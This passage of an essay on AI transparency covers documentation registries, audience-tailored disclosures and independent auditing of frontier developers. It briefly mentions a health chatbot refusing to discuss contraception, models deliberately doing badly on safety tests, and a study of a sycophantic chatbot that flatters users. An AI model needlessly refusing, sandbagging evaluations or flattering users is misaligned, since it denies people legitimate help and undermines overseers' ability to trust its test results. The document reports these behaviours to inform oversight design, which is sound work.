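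The registry gives every artefact the same basic metadata, so people can compare documents from different projects. It also tracks versions across releases, links each artefact to the duties it serves under the AI Act, and uses tags to identify the people who need it. A lender's bias test might have an entry with its date, its owner, the relevant article of the Act and the model version, say 3.2. When the lender releases version 3.3, anyone can see that the test applies only to 3.2 and that nobody has repeated it.

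Karanxha and Ofem designed the registry to work with Z-Inspection. Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues based this process, described in *Z-Inspection®*, on applied ethics and the EU expert group's definition of trustworthy AI. It has three phases: Set-Up, Assess and Resolve. The assessors work through scenarios and map the ethical issues, then refine their requirements and turn unresolved gaps into improvements. This feedback loop is unusual, but Karanxha and Ofem found that the process has no dedicated method for evaluating transparency over the lifecycle. The registry would give the assessors current documents to examine and a place to record what was missing.

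*Evaluating Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha, 2025), a thesis written for the EU research project MANOLO, pairs the registry with a catalogue of what each group needs to know, a scorecard for rating the documentation, and a backlog of remaining work. The metadata are in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and software can read. Karanxha notes that empirical validation is still pending, so the registry is a detailed design with no record of use. If nobody ran a bias test, the registry cannot supply the results, but it should make the gap easier to see.

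### A running account of a model's behaviour

The methods described so far mostly document what people did. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a maintained record of what a model does. They worry that analysts who run LIME or similar methods separately may repeat each other's work or reach incompatible explanations of the same model. They want one shared account that grows as the model produces more outputs.

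The record has five components: a store of observations, a definition of the kind of simple model allowed as a stand-in, procedures for building and updating the stand-in, the current stand-in, and documentation that would let an outsider audit and maintain the rest. The stand-in must agree with the original model on every recorded observation. Müller and colleagues take this condition from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a good scientific theory must fit everything observed but need not describe a hidden reality. They therefore do not claim to have found the original model's true reasoning.

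They tried the idea on a small neural network that uses seven measurements to sort abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. For each animal, their software stores the measurements, the network's output and LIME's importance scores. It then looks for a rule made of ranges for up to three of the most important measurements. A rule might put an animal in the oldest class if its shell weight and diameter each fall within certain limits.

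The software makes an update when LIME picks out a combination of measurements that has not come up before, when the animal falls outside every existing range, or when the rule gives a different answer from the network. Depending on the case, it adds a rule, widens a range, or breaks up the faulty rule and redistributes its observations. After 4,177 observations, the software had made 187 updates, and 20 rules reproduced all the network's recorded answers.

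This procedure has an advantage over a handwritten log, because nobody has to decide whether a discrepancy is important enough to record. But the rules describe how the network classifies shellfish, and the network was right only 64% of the time in validation, so the rules reproduce its mistakes. They are also not guaranteed to hold for animals that the network has not yet classified.

The biggest limitation of Müller and colleagues' method is that it assumes a fixed model. If developers retrain or replace the model, they need a new record, although they can reuse the old inputs to probe the new model. A lender that retrained its model every month could get a detailed account of each version by making a new record each time, but it would still need something like a Reward Report to explain how one version led to the next.

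### An invented example: a hospital triage model

The hospital in this example is fictitious, and so are its figures. Its emergency department receives 200 patients a day. On 3 March 2025 it starts using a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and nurses first see anyone who scores 30 or more. A supplier's language model, version 2.1, reads the reception notes and extracts symptoms for the scoring model. The release document contains these claims:

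- The training data cover 80,000 visits to the main site between 2021 and 2023.
- The model flags 90% of urgent patients. In a test on 5,000 visits, it flagged 450 of the 500 urgent patients, including 90 of the 100 who were over 80.
- Nurses should expect about 45 flagged patients a day. The model also flagged 675 of the 4,500 patients who were not urgent, and (450 + 675) / 5,000 × 200 = 45.
- Nurses use the scores to decide whom to see first.

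The document also states when someone must add to the log. An operations engineer repeats the test every month on recent visits, and a result more than two percentage points below the last signed figure requires an entry. Any retraining, change of threshold or new version from the supplier also requires one. For a new version from the supplier, the engineer has three days to test the system and write the entry.

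| Event | Log entry | Signed by | Earlier claim it invalidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data refresh, 8 September 2025 | New training data: 95,000 visits to two sites, 2023–25. The model flags 455 of 500 urgent patients (91%), but only 78 of 100 over 80. Nurses will assess all patients over 80 by hand for now. | Lead data scientist and head of emergency medicine | The description of the training data, and the 90% figure for patients over 80 |
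| Threshold change, 10 November 2025 | The threshold falls from 30 to 25. The model flags 475 of 500 urgent patients (95%), including 90 of 100 over 80, and 1,035 of 4,500 others. Assessment by hand ends. | Head of emergency medicine | The threshold of 30, and the estimate of 45 flagged patients a day (now about 60) |
| Supplier's model update, 5 March 2026 | The supplier moved the hospital to version 2.2 on 2 March. The model flags 460 of 500 urgent patients (92%). The hospital has returned to version 2.1, which the supplier will support until 31 August. | Operations engineer and clinical safety lead | The 95% figure, for the 600 patients who arrived while version 2.2 was running |
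| Retirement, 31 August 2026 | The hospital stops using the model. It will keep the log, the scores and every version of its own model for eight years. | Medical director | The claim that nurses use the scores to decide whom to see first |

The model was refreshed because it had found only 430 of 500 urgent patients, or 86%, in the August test. Retraining improved the model on average but made it worse for older patients. The data scientist could vouch for that result, but the head of emergency medicine had to decide how to protect those patients, so both signed.

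Nobody changed the model in November, so a record organised only by model version would have omitted the event. Yet the event gave the nurses about 15 more flagged patients a day than they had expected from the release document.

The supplier's update shows most clearly why the intermediate entries are useful. The November entry shows that the system had become worse, whereas someone who had only the release document would compare 92% with the original 90% and conclude that it had improved. About 60 of the 600 patients who arrived during those three days would have been urgent, so the hospital probably missed about two more urgent patients than it otherwise would have (60 × 0.03 = 1.8). Because the entry has exact dates, the safety lead knows whose files to review.

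The retirement entry matters to anyone who complains later. A patient who asks in 2027 about her visit on 3 March 2026 can find out which versions produced her score and which threshold applied. The hospital has to pay for the tests and the staff time, but without the record it would have to reconstruct that day from emails.

### Fixed versions and change logs

A supporter of certificates may object that a constantly revised record commits nobody to anything. If the hospital could replace "95%" with "92%" when its results got worse, it could later deny having promised more.

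The answer is to keep every version and make corrections by adding entries. The hospital's March entry limits the period for which the 95% figure held, but the November entry stays as it was. A Reward Report's changelog is similar, with dates, reasons and references to earlier reports. The people who sign an entry are committed to it until a later one supersedes it. The hospital's log therefore contains five dated commitments, including the release document, while a single certificate would contain one.

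A record kept throughout development works only if nobody can secretly rewrite an old entry, and a version number alone won't prevent that. One solution is to compute a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposit it with an outside body such as a regulator. Anyone with access to the entry can then recompute the code and compare it with the deposited one.

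The objection still has some force, because a log shows when an organisation weakens a promise but does not prevent it. The hospital could sign an entry tomorrow that accepts 85%, and the log would still be in order. Preventing that requires a fixed minimum in a contract, law or certification standard that the hospital cannot change by itself.

### Triggers and owners

Another objection is that "continuing" is too vague to check, because an organisation told to keep its documentation up to date can nearly always claim to be doing so.

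The duty is much more specific when it names the events that trigger it and the people who must carry it out. In the traffic example, the officials must meet every six weeks, and the report lists other grounds for a review, including collisions, near misses, security breaches and any mismatch between earlier reports and the system's behaviour. At the hospital, an auditor could see from the supplier's list of releases that version 2.2 appeared on 2 March, then check whether the engineer had signed an entry by 5 March.

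Gilbert and colleagues prepared a Reward Report on BlenderBot 3 with help from Meta's team. As of January 2023, Meta had not published a schedule for retraining the chatbot or specified any event that would prompt a new report, though the report suggests that a major public controversy might. Readers benefit from knowing that no trigger exists, but filling in the template did not lead Meta to set one.

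The wording of a trigger also matters. In the traffic example, the agencies must still agree on what counts as a "significant" change, and the transport department has discretion over whether some changes require a new report, so the inaction of May could happen again. The hospital's two-point rule leaves less room for discretion, but a numerical rule covers only what someone thought to measure. The residents' complaints about diesel vehicles did not come from any of the figures the officials were monitoring. For such cases, Gilbert and colleagues suggest a trigger that lets a defined group of affected people demand an audit.

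Even precise triggers are hard to enforce if the log is the only evidence that an event happened. An auditor can check the log of model updates against the supplier's release list, but the hospital changes the threshold on its own computers, and no outside list of those changes exists. If staff failed to log a change, an auditor reading only the log would not notice, though continuous monitoring of the system could reveal it.

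## The case for judging transparency by what its audiences need

The invented hospital's log would let the safety lead find every patient who arrived while the worse version of the model was running. It would be much less useful to one of those patients. She could learn in 2027 that the hospital was using version 2.2 with a threshold of 25 on 3 March 2026, and still not know whether the model made her wait longer or whether she has grounds for a complaint.

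On the audience view, the log is transparent to the safety lead but not to the patient, who lacks the time and knowledge to use it to decide whether to complain. No list of contents is therefore adequate in itself, because it leaves out who will read the document and why. Accurate additions can even make a document worse if they make the sentence a reader needs harder to find.

Krook and colleagues heard examples of both problems in their workshops with companies, policymakers and academics. One participant described a doctor who receives an AI result suggesting that a patient probably has cancer. The doctor needs to know how the system reached that result, so a label such as "assisted by AI" is far too little. Another participant thought a complicated explanation could be counterproductive for someone who just wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

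### What each reader has to decide

For a lender's credit-scoring model, the main readers and their needs would be roughly as follows.

| Reader | Decision | Information needed | Stage | Useful form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether to fix, retrain or build on the model | Data sources and cleaning, training settings, models it derives from, known failures, earlier test results | From data collection onwards | Detailed, searchable record |
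| Deploying organisation (the lender) | Whether to buy the model, how to configure it, when to stop using it | Suitable uses, what the scores mean for the business, changes between versions | Before purchase and at every update | Summary with links to the details, and staff training |
| Regulators | Whether to intervene | Risks and the measures against them, results by group, incidents, names of those responsible | Before release for some systems, and after complaints or incidents | Standard file with a plain summary |
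| Auditors | Whether the developer's claims are true | Test procedures, raw results, version identifiers, logs | During development and after release | Original records and access to the system |
| End users (loan officers) | Whether to rely on a particular score | Where the model tends to fail, and when to overrule it | Before first use and while using it | Training, and short warnings on the screen |
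| People affected (loan applicants) | Whether to accept, correct or contest the result | That a model was involved, the main reasons, the personal data it used, whom to contact | When they receive the decision | Plain letter, or a conversation with someone who can change the result |

Researchers have mostly interviewed developers and business customers, so the needs of those groups are the best documented. The last row is largely inferred from what a refused applicant would have to do next.

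Job titles are also a crude guide to what people need. *Human Resource Management and AI* (2025) argues that transparency has to connect with the decisions people in a profession make, and that identifying those decisions takes in-depth research into how they work. It focuses on recruiters, who interpret an AI system's output partly by talking to their peers. A documentation team that had never watched recruiters at work could easily provide information they don't need.

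### IBM's interviews at a healthcare AI organisation

Richards and colleagues' seven-step method for writing FactSheets begins with interviews of future readers. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, three of the method's creators, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), evaluated it by following a healthcare AI organisation that documented four models over three months. One model predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. Another helped fraud investigators at Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, find relevant passages in insurance policies.

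Piorkowski and colleagues interviewed six people who wrote the FactSheets and ten who used them. The readers rated the two finished FactSheets on seven qualities, including completeness and clarity, and gave high marks for all of them. Nine of the ten thought them better than the documentation they had used before. Whenever a reader gave less than the top mark, the interviewer asked what was missing, and seven readers named something:

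- A business analyst wanted to know which ranges of the performance scores were good or bad.
- A data scientist asked for a history of the model's evaluations and for customers' feedback.
- A researcher wanted details of how the team had cleaned the data, and definitions of bias and explainability.
- Someone in a regulatory role asked about known risks and the steps taken against them.
- A product manager wanted prices, the names of customers and links to marketing material.

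The requests overlapped in places, but most were specific to one or two jobs. The analyst's request is the most revealing. The scores were already in the FactSheet, so anyone checking it for completeness would have found them. But the analyst could not connect them to the business problem, and asked, "What do they mean for me and the situation that I'm trying to evaluate?"

One data scientist skipped the interviews to save time and drafted a FactSheet from a published example. The team then found that much of the draft was wrong for its readers and rewrote it. In five of the seven interviews with writers, the writers said the method had revealed needs they had not known about.

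This is good evidence that people in different jobs miss different things, though it comes from ten readers, and the researchers were from IBM and evaluating an IBM method. It is weaker evidence that the FactSheets improved anyone's decisions, because Piorkowski and colleagues asked readers for their opinions and did not test their decisions. None of the readers was a patient whose risk of death the model had predicted.

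### Teachers, school technology staff and developers

In *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education*, Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin (2022) worked with people outside the developers' own organisation. They combined datasheets, model cards and FactSheets into one framework and tried it out while building an AI tool for a training company. They then interviewed nine educators, five people who ran technology in schools and four AI practitioners, all in the United Kingdom, and revised the framework between the two rounds.

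The framework sorts readers into three tiers by technical background. AI researchers and practitioners need the type of model, its settings and how developers processed the data. Technology specialists also need accuracy figures, the main factors behind a prediction, and the make-up of the data by characteristics such as gender and race. For teachers and parents, the developer must also add explanations in ordinary sentences, run tests with sample users, and train a member of staff to recognise when the system is likely to be wrong. For instance, a school with pupils who speak Oromo, an Ethiopian language, should know if the product relies on a translation service that handles Oromo badly.

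Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that lay readers take the most work to serve, because someone has to turn technical facts into usable advice, though people often assume they need less than experts. One educator called the material for the general public "too esoteric", and Chaudhry and colleagues prepared a separate version for schools that defines the technical terms. However, the tiers are cumulative. Taken literally, this means a system is not transparent to a parent unless the parent also has the trained parameter values, which is hard to reconcile with judging transparency by what each audience needs.

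The interviews also revealed a problem with relying on audiences to say what they need. None of the nine educators had previously discussed ethical AI and the documentation they should expect from a supplier. The AI practitioners said they put little effort into transparency because schools did not ask for it. A company that waited for requests would therefore have documented almost nothing. The interviewees' approval of the framework is only modest support for it, since the researchers described it to them and then asked whether it would be useful. The researchers also interviewed no pupils or parents.

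### Companies that build on open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained parameters, or weights, but usually don't release the training data or code. A company that wants to build on such a model often gets most of its information from the model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large model repository, in January 2026. All but two had some kind of model card, and 75% had fields dedicated to safety. Chae and colleagues still argue that the cards fail these companies in two ways.

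Many safety statements are too vague to test. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" applies to nearly every language model. A company can't use it to plan without knowing which tests the developer ran, what went wrong, and whether the safeguards kept working over a long conversation or in role-play.

The cards also often omit a model's heritage, meaning the other models that shaped it. Suppose a company builds a health chatbot on a small model that its developer trained on a larger model's answers, and the card omits this. If the chatbot refuses to discuss contraception, the company cannot tell whether the refusal came from the larger model or the developer added it. Nor can the company judge what other behaviors came from the larger model's answers.

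Even the permitted uses can be hard for a developer to establish. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample, mostly under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has a separate usage policy with restrictions, but the model cards and licences do not mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy would be enforceable, because the licence already grants broad, unconditional rights.

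Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that covers a model's origins and its behaviour under realistic misuse, along with a standard acceptable-use policy and a licence that incorporates it. Their diagnosis is more convincing than their percentages, because they measured safety content largely by searching for keywords, so a vague disclaimer could count in a card's favour. They also infer companies' needs from the cards and the law, without interviewing the companies.

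*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on ethics and AI with documentation frameworks, earlier studies and ten model cards, and found a similar mismatch. Model developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook explainability, user autonomy and fairness. The readers of model cards are often developers who must check that their own systems meet ethical requirements, so the mismatch affects even the audience that model cards serve best.

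### Whether readers understand and use disclosures

Interviews show what people think would help them, and experiments can test whether it does. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short card with a full impact assessment report, a document on a system's expected benefits and harms. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each read the card for one of two hypothetical supermarket systems and the report for the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

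After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Developers and experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
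|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (65) | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts (65) | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public (105) | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public using the card scored higher than either group of professionals using the report. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed slightly between groups, but it suggests that a bad format can offset much of the benefit of expertise. The report covered the same material as the card at greater length, so the result is a problem for anyone who judges documents by what they contain.

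A high score meant that the email was specific, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments, but not that the recommendation was right. Some participants also found the card too simple for a complex decision, and one developer suspected that something was missing from the overall picture.

Experiments on chatbot notices give less encouraging results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test of a notice modelled on the AI Act's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. Most participants learned little from it, presumably because they already knew they were talking to an AI. In the control group, which saw no such notice, 29.5% later remembered seeing one. A different notice, disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, did reduce persuasion. But its effect may fade as people get used to it, and the researchers had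 made it unusually prominent and chosen issues on which AI could change people's minds.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter its users. A basic AI label did not significantly change how they saw the chatbot. When a label disclosed the sycophancy, people considered the chatbot less objective but felt just as understood by it, and the label had only a limited effect on their susceptibility to its advice. People can evidently understand and believe a warning and still act much as they would have without it.

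### Turning needs into requirements and testing them

Bogucka and colleagues designed their card with three focus groups, each mixing developers, compliance experts and ordinary people. The 12 participants sorted their ideas into things the card must have, should have, could have and would not have, then sketched their own cards. The researchers grouped the ideas into eight requirements. For example, participants wanted to be able to contact someone about problems, so one requirement was to show how to report a concern and who is responsible for the system. The finished card has a section with reporting channels and the company's registered address.

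A lender could do the same. If refused applicants say in interviews that they want to know whether the lender got their salary right, the lender might require every refusal letter to state the income figure the model used and explain how to correct it, a requirement specific enough to test.

To test comprehension, the lender could ask readers which figure the model used and what they could do about a mistake. To test decision quality, it could give 200 volunteers fictional payslips and refusal letters, with a wrong income figure in half of the letters. Suppose that with the old letter, 30 of the 100 people with a wrong figure challenge the refusal, and so do 30 of the 100 with a correct one. The old letter has not helped them to tell the cases apart. If another 200 volunteers receive the new letter, and 75 of those with a wrong figure challenge the refusal but only 10 of those with a correct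 one do, the new letter has helped a great deal. A letter that only encouraged complaints might produce 75 challenges in each group, so the lender has to count challenges in both.

Testing whether people can contest a decision requires real applicants. The lender would record how many of those with a wrong figure submitted a correction, how long it took, and whether anyone reconsidered the loan. If 75 people spotted an error but only five got a new decision, rewriting the letter again would not help. Asking readers whether they liked the letter is cheaper, but a long explanation may well make people like the lender without helping them judge its decisions.

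### Conflicting needs and missing readers

Even with good tests, a developer cannot satisfy everyone. The compliance expert wants more detail and the shopper wants less, but both read the same card. Regulators want documents in a uniform format so that they can compare companies, while a FactSheet tailored to one hospital's staff may be hard to compare with anything. Some conflicts arise because people can misuse what is disclosed. If investigators published the patterns that make them suspect fraud, they could make it easier for an honest clinic to challenge a mistake but also teach dishonest clinics to avoid detection.

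What an audience asks for may also differ from what it needs to make a sound decision. Three of the readers in IBM's study wanted more about how the model compared with competitors' products. That is reasonable for people who have to sell the model, but meeting every such request would turn the document into marketing material. Someone has to choose which decisions the document should support, and interviews alone are not enough to make that choice.

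The people a system affects have the least say in this choice. The IBM study included no patients, and the education study included no pupils. Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about their Evaluation Cards. Karanxha and Ofem found that stakeholder inclusion is a persistent gap in methods for assessing transparency. Bogucka and colleagues did recruit members of the public, but they had them read about imaginary supermarkets, and none of these readers had been harmed by the systems described.

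Disclosure without context might also make people anxious. This is an obvious concern in recruitment, where Lee and Cha (2023), in *FAT-CAT*, studied explainability and the adoption of an AI system. A candidate who learns only that software scored her interview may worry that her accent or webcam counted against her, and have no way to find out. The employer could avoid much of this worry by listing the criteria and naming someone who can review the score. The risk of anxiety is a reason to ask candidates how a notice made them feel as well as what they understood, though it hardly justifies hiding the software from them.

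### Seeing a system and being able to govern it

A deeper criticism is that readers may be limited in what they can do with information, even when it suits their needs. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object to equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and ask whether opening a "black box" would be enough, even if it were possible.

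Seeing information, understanding it and acting on it are separate steps, and each can fail. A lender could publish its model's entire code without helping applicants understand it. It could then explain the code clearly enough for every applicant to know exactly why the model refused them. They would still be unable to change the decision if the lender offered no appeal and every other lender used the same model.

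*Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, presumably people able and willing to question what they are shown. Applicants seldom have the time, and the teachers in Chaudhry and colleagues' study did not know what to ask. Journalists, consumer groups and regulators are more plausible candidates, so a document that no borrower reads may still protect borrowers if one of these groups reads it.

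The audience view can answer part of the criticism by including whether people can contest a decision among its tests. Krook and colleagues' toolkit gives the example of a government that uses software to decide how much support each job seeker receives. The simple solution is a disclaimer that the software can make mistakes, and the better one adds training on its limitations, timely support and an appeals procedure. But an appeals procedure is not documentation, and better writing cannot replace it where one is needed.

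Chae and colleagues discuss a related objection from legal scholarship, that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, impose costs and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. That is a fair defence of model cards, but it does not address what the loan applicant needs.

### Several layers from one record

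The most practical answer to conflicting needs is to keep one detailed record and show each reader a different part of it. Reuel and colleagues do this with Evaluation Cards, which have a summary mode and a research mode. If a developer has not published the settings used in a test, researchers see a list of the missing fields, while policy readers see the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also has three fixed headings, for what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Interviewees liked the cards, and one thought the time saved was "huge", but Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested the cards' usability systematically.

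Others have independently reached the same design. Bogucka and colleagues' card has a QR code that leads to the full report. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) assumes that parents and teachers are unlikely to consult technical papers, so it proposes a kind of nutrition label for a model's effects on people, with links to the underlying measurements and transcripts. Piorkowski and colleagues expect documentation to have a top level that suits nearly everyone, with specialised levels beneath it.

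Layering also answers the worry that full documentation overloads people. Chaudhry and colleagues separate what a company should record from what it should show to users. Drivers don't want to know how a car's autopilot recognises each road sign, but they do need to know that they shouldn't trust it in heavy rain. The manufacturer can discover that only if it has recorded how the system performed in different weather. The audience view depends on the continuing view here, because summaries for users can only be current if the records they draw on are kept up to date.

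Layered documentation cannot supply information that nobody recorded. Software could have reformatted the FactSheet's scores for the business analyst, but someone would still have had to judge what range was acceptable. Whoever writes the top layer also has a good deal of power over what most people learn. The lender's model wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants overall and 13% of women over 60. A summary with room for one error rate would probably give the 4%, and a 62-year-old woman would have no reason to look further. It is also unclear how often people follow the links to the full document. Participants in the supermarket study worked from either the card or the report, so the results do not show whether readers of a summary consult the full document when they should.

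Readers also need a way to tell whether the summary is true. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) points out that people who use generative AI cannot easily tell whether a label about data practices is accurate or complete, because they cannot see where their data go. Similarly, the loan applicant can compare the income figure in her letter with her payslip, but she cannot check the 4%.

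## The case for independent checking

The loan applicant could not check the 4% even if the lender published every test file. She would need the training to read the files, and some way of knowing that nobody had left out an unfavourable test. Publishing everything could also do harm, because the lender's files contain other customers' finances, and a chatbot developer's files may contain details that would help someone make a weapon.

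On the verification view, independent experts should examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for doing this at frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available.

### Why publication is not enough

Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because publishing it could help people who want to cause such harm. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important as models improve. Companies may use some dangerous models only in-house, where outsiders who test public products will not encounter them. Models may also learn to do badly on safety tests on purpose, which is hard to detect from their answers alone.

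Developers have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves. They must decide whether a model is too risky to release while competing to release it, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Even staff who face no pressure may share their colleagues' mistaken assumptions. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. They also describe cases in which British and American government testers found safety problems that AI developers fixed before release. Those cases show that outside testers can find problems worth fixing, but not how often they do.

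There is also a commercial argument for independent checking. Suppose two developers advertise strong safeguards but only one has paid for them. Customers who can't tell the difference will probably buy the cheaper product, so the careful developer loses money. A credible audit would let it prove that it has the safeguards it advertises.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead. The audited model might be the company's safest, while a version made for one customer has weaker safeguards. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company might also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor assessed.

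They would leave most of this work to private organisations, since governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and pace. Governments would still set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

### How an audit proceeds

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early framework for auditing AI inside companies. It is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. One of the paper's invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when its software detects a smile.

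In the scoping stage, auditors review the system's purpose and the harm it might cause. They then map the people involved in building it and begin listing the ways it could fail. For the photo booth, they might list that it could ignore some customers' smiles. Next they collect the project's documents, including any datasheets and model cards, and test the system for the failures they listed. During reflection, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on a plan to reduce the remaining risks.

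SMACTR lets auditors intervene before release, when changes are easiest to make, and as employees they can see material that outsiders cannot. But they work for the company they are examining, and the public may never see their report. An independent audit follows much the same steps, with outsiders making the judgements.

Suppose a hypothetical developer says its chatbot refuses 98% of dangerous requests about biology. Auditors first agree on which risks and systems they will examine, what they will leave out and why. They then make the claim checkable by establishing which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on and what the developer counted as a refusal.

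The auditors next examine the original logs, which show that the developer tried 1,250 requests, discarded 250 as ambiguous and reported that the chatbot had refused 980 of the other 1,000. The chatbot had also refused 170 of the discarded requests, so the refusal rate for the full set is (980 + 170) / 1,250 = 92%. The auditors interview the staff who discarded the 250 and conclude that most of those requests were clear.

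The auditors also run their own tests, repeating a sample of the developer's work and adding private requests that the developer has agreed not to use for training. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that they cannot adjust them afterwards. The auditors should also check that they are testing the version customers use.

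The developer may correct factual errors in the draft findings, and the auditors keep a record of its objections. The final report gives the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommended fixes. Directors and senior executives receive the full text. The public may get a summary, with a statement from the auditors that it is fair. During follow-up, the auditors check whether the developer has replaced the 98% with 92% or improved the chatbot.

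METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, went through several of these steps when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published the original review with the updated one and added an appendix on how they differed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines, and promised another review if the revision contained anything else that materially affected its opinion.

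### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels grade the audit, not the company's safeguards, so a very thorough audit could still conclude that those safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and actual practice, and anything the company conceals |
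| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of how key systems work internally, samples of training and test logs, incident history, staff across several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
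| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new techniques that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

The levels would support different conclusions about the invented chatbot. At AAL-1, auditors could report that they found no glaring problem in three weeks of testing, but they might accept the developer's account of its 1,000 requests and never learn of the other 250. At AAL-2, they would reproduce some of the original tests and be much more likely to find the omission. At AAL-3, they could also say whether the company was running another powerful model without the same safeguards. An AAL-4 conclusion should convince even a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues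 envision this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

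Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR itself had said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, so "audited to AAL-1" means less than many readers would assume.

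### Living assessments

An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days. In December 2025, most outside assessments were still done only once, and companies often changed their systems without having them reassessed. Brundage and colleagues propose "living assessments", in which each finding remains valid only while its stated assumptions hold.

The auditors must therefore state the conditions under which each finding applies, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. They must also define a material change, one big enough to require another review. For the invented chatbot, they might write that the 92% applies to version 3, with the biology filter on, for people using the public app.

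If one of these conditions fails, the finding lapses automatically. If the developer replaced version 3 in the app, the published 92% would be marked "under review" until the auditors had tested the new version. If the developer turned off the filter for business customers, the finding would still hold for the app, but the developer could not use the 92% to reassure those customers. Auditors can also give findings an expiry date, as certifiers do.

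The timing of the checks depends on how quickly each part of the company changes. Auditors might examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. They would also review each training run, release or serious incident to check whether the company had followed its controls and made a sensible decision about the risk. The model's behaviour, its settings and the ways people use it can change on any day, so software would monitor them continuously and alert the auditors when any of them moved outside agreed limits. A lead auditor would combine the results, since an alert about the chatbot's refusals might be more significant if the head of safety had just resigned.

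Deciding what should set off an alert is difficult. Suppose the software sends the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests each week, drawn at random from a large private collection. If the true refusal rate is 92%, the weekly count will average 920 and typically vary by about nine through chance (√(1,000 × 0.92 × 0.08) ≈ 8.6). An alert at 910 or below would give a false alarm every seven or eight weeks. An alert at 890 or below would almost never give one, but in most weeks it would miss a real fall to 90%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new assessment.

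They also want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, and suggest a public tracker that lists each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions. Information security and aviation already have versions of this system. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

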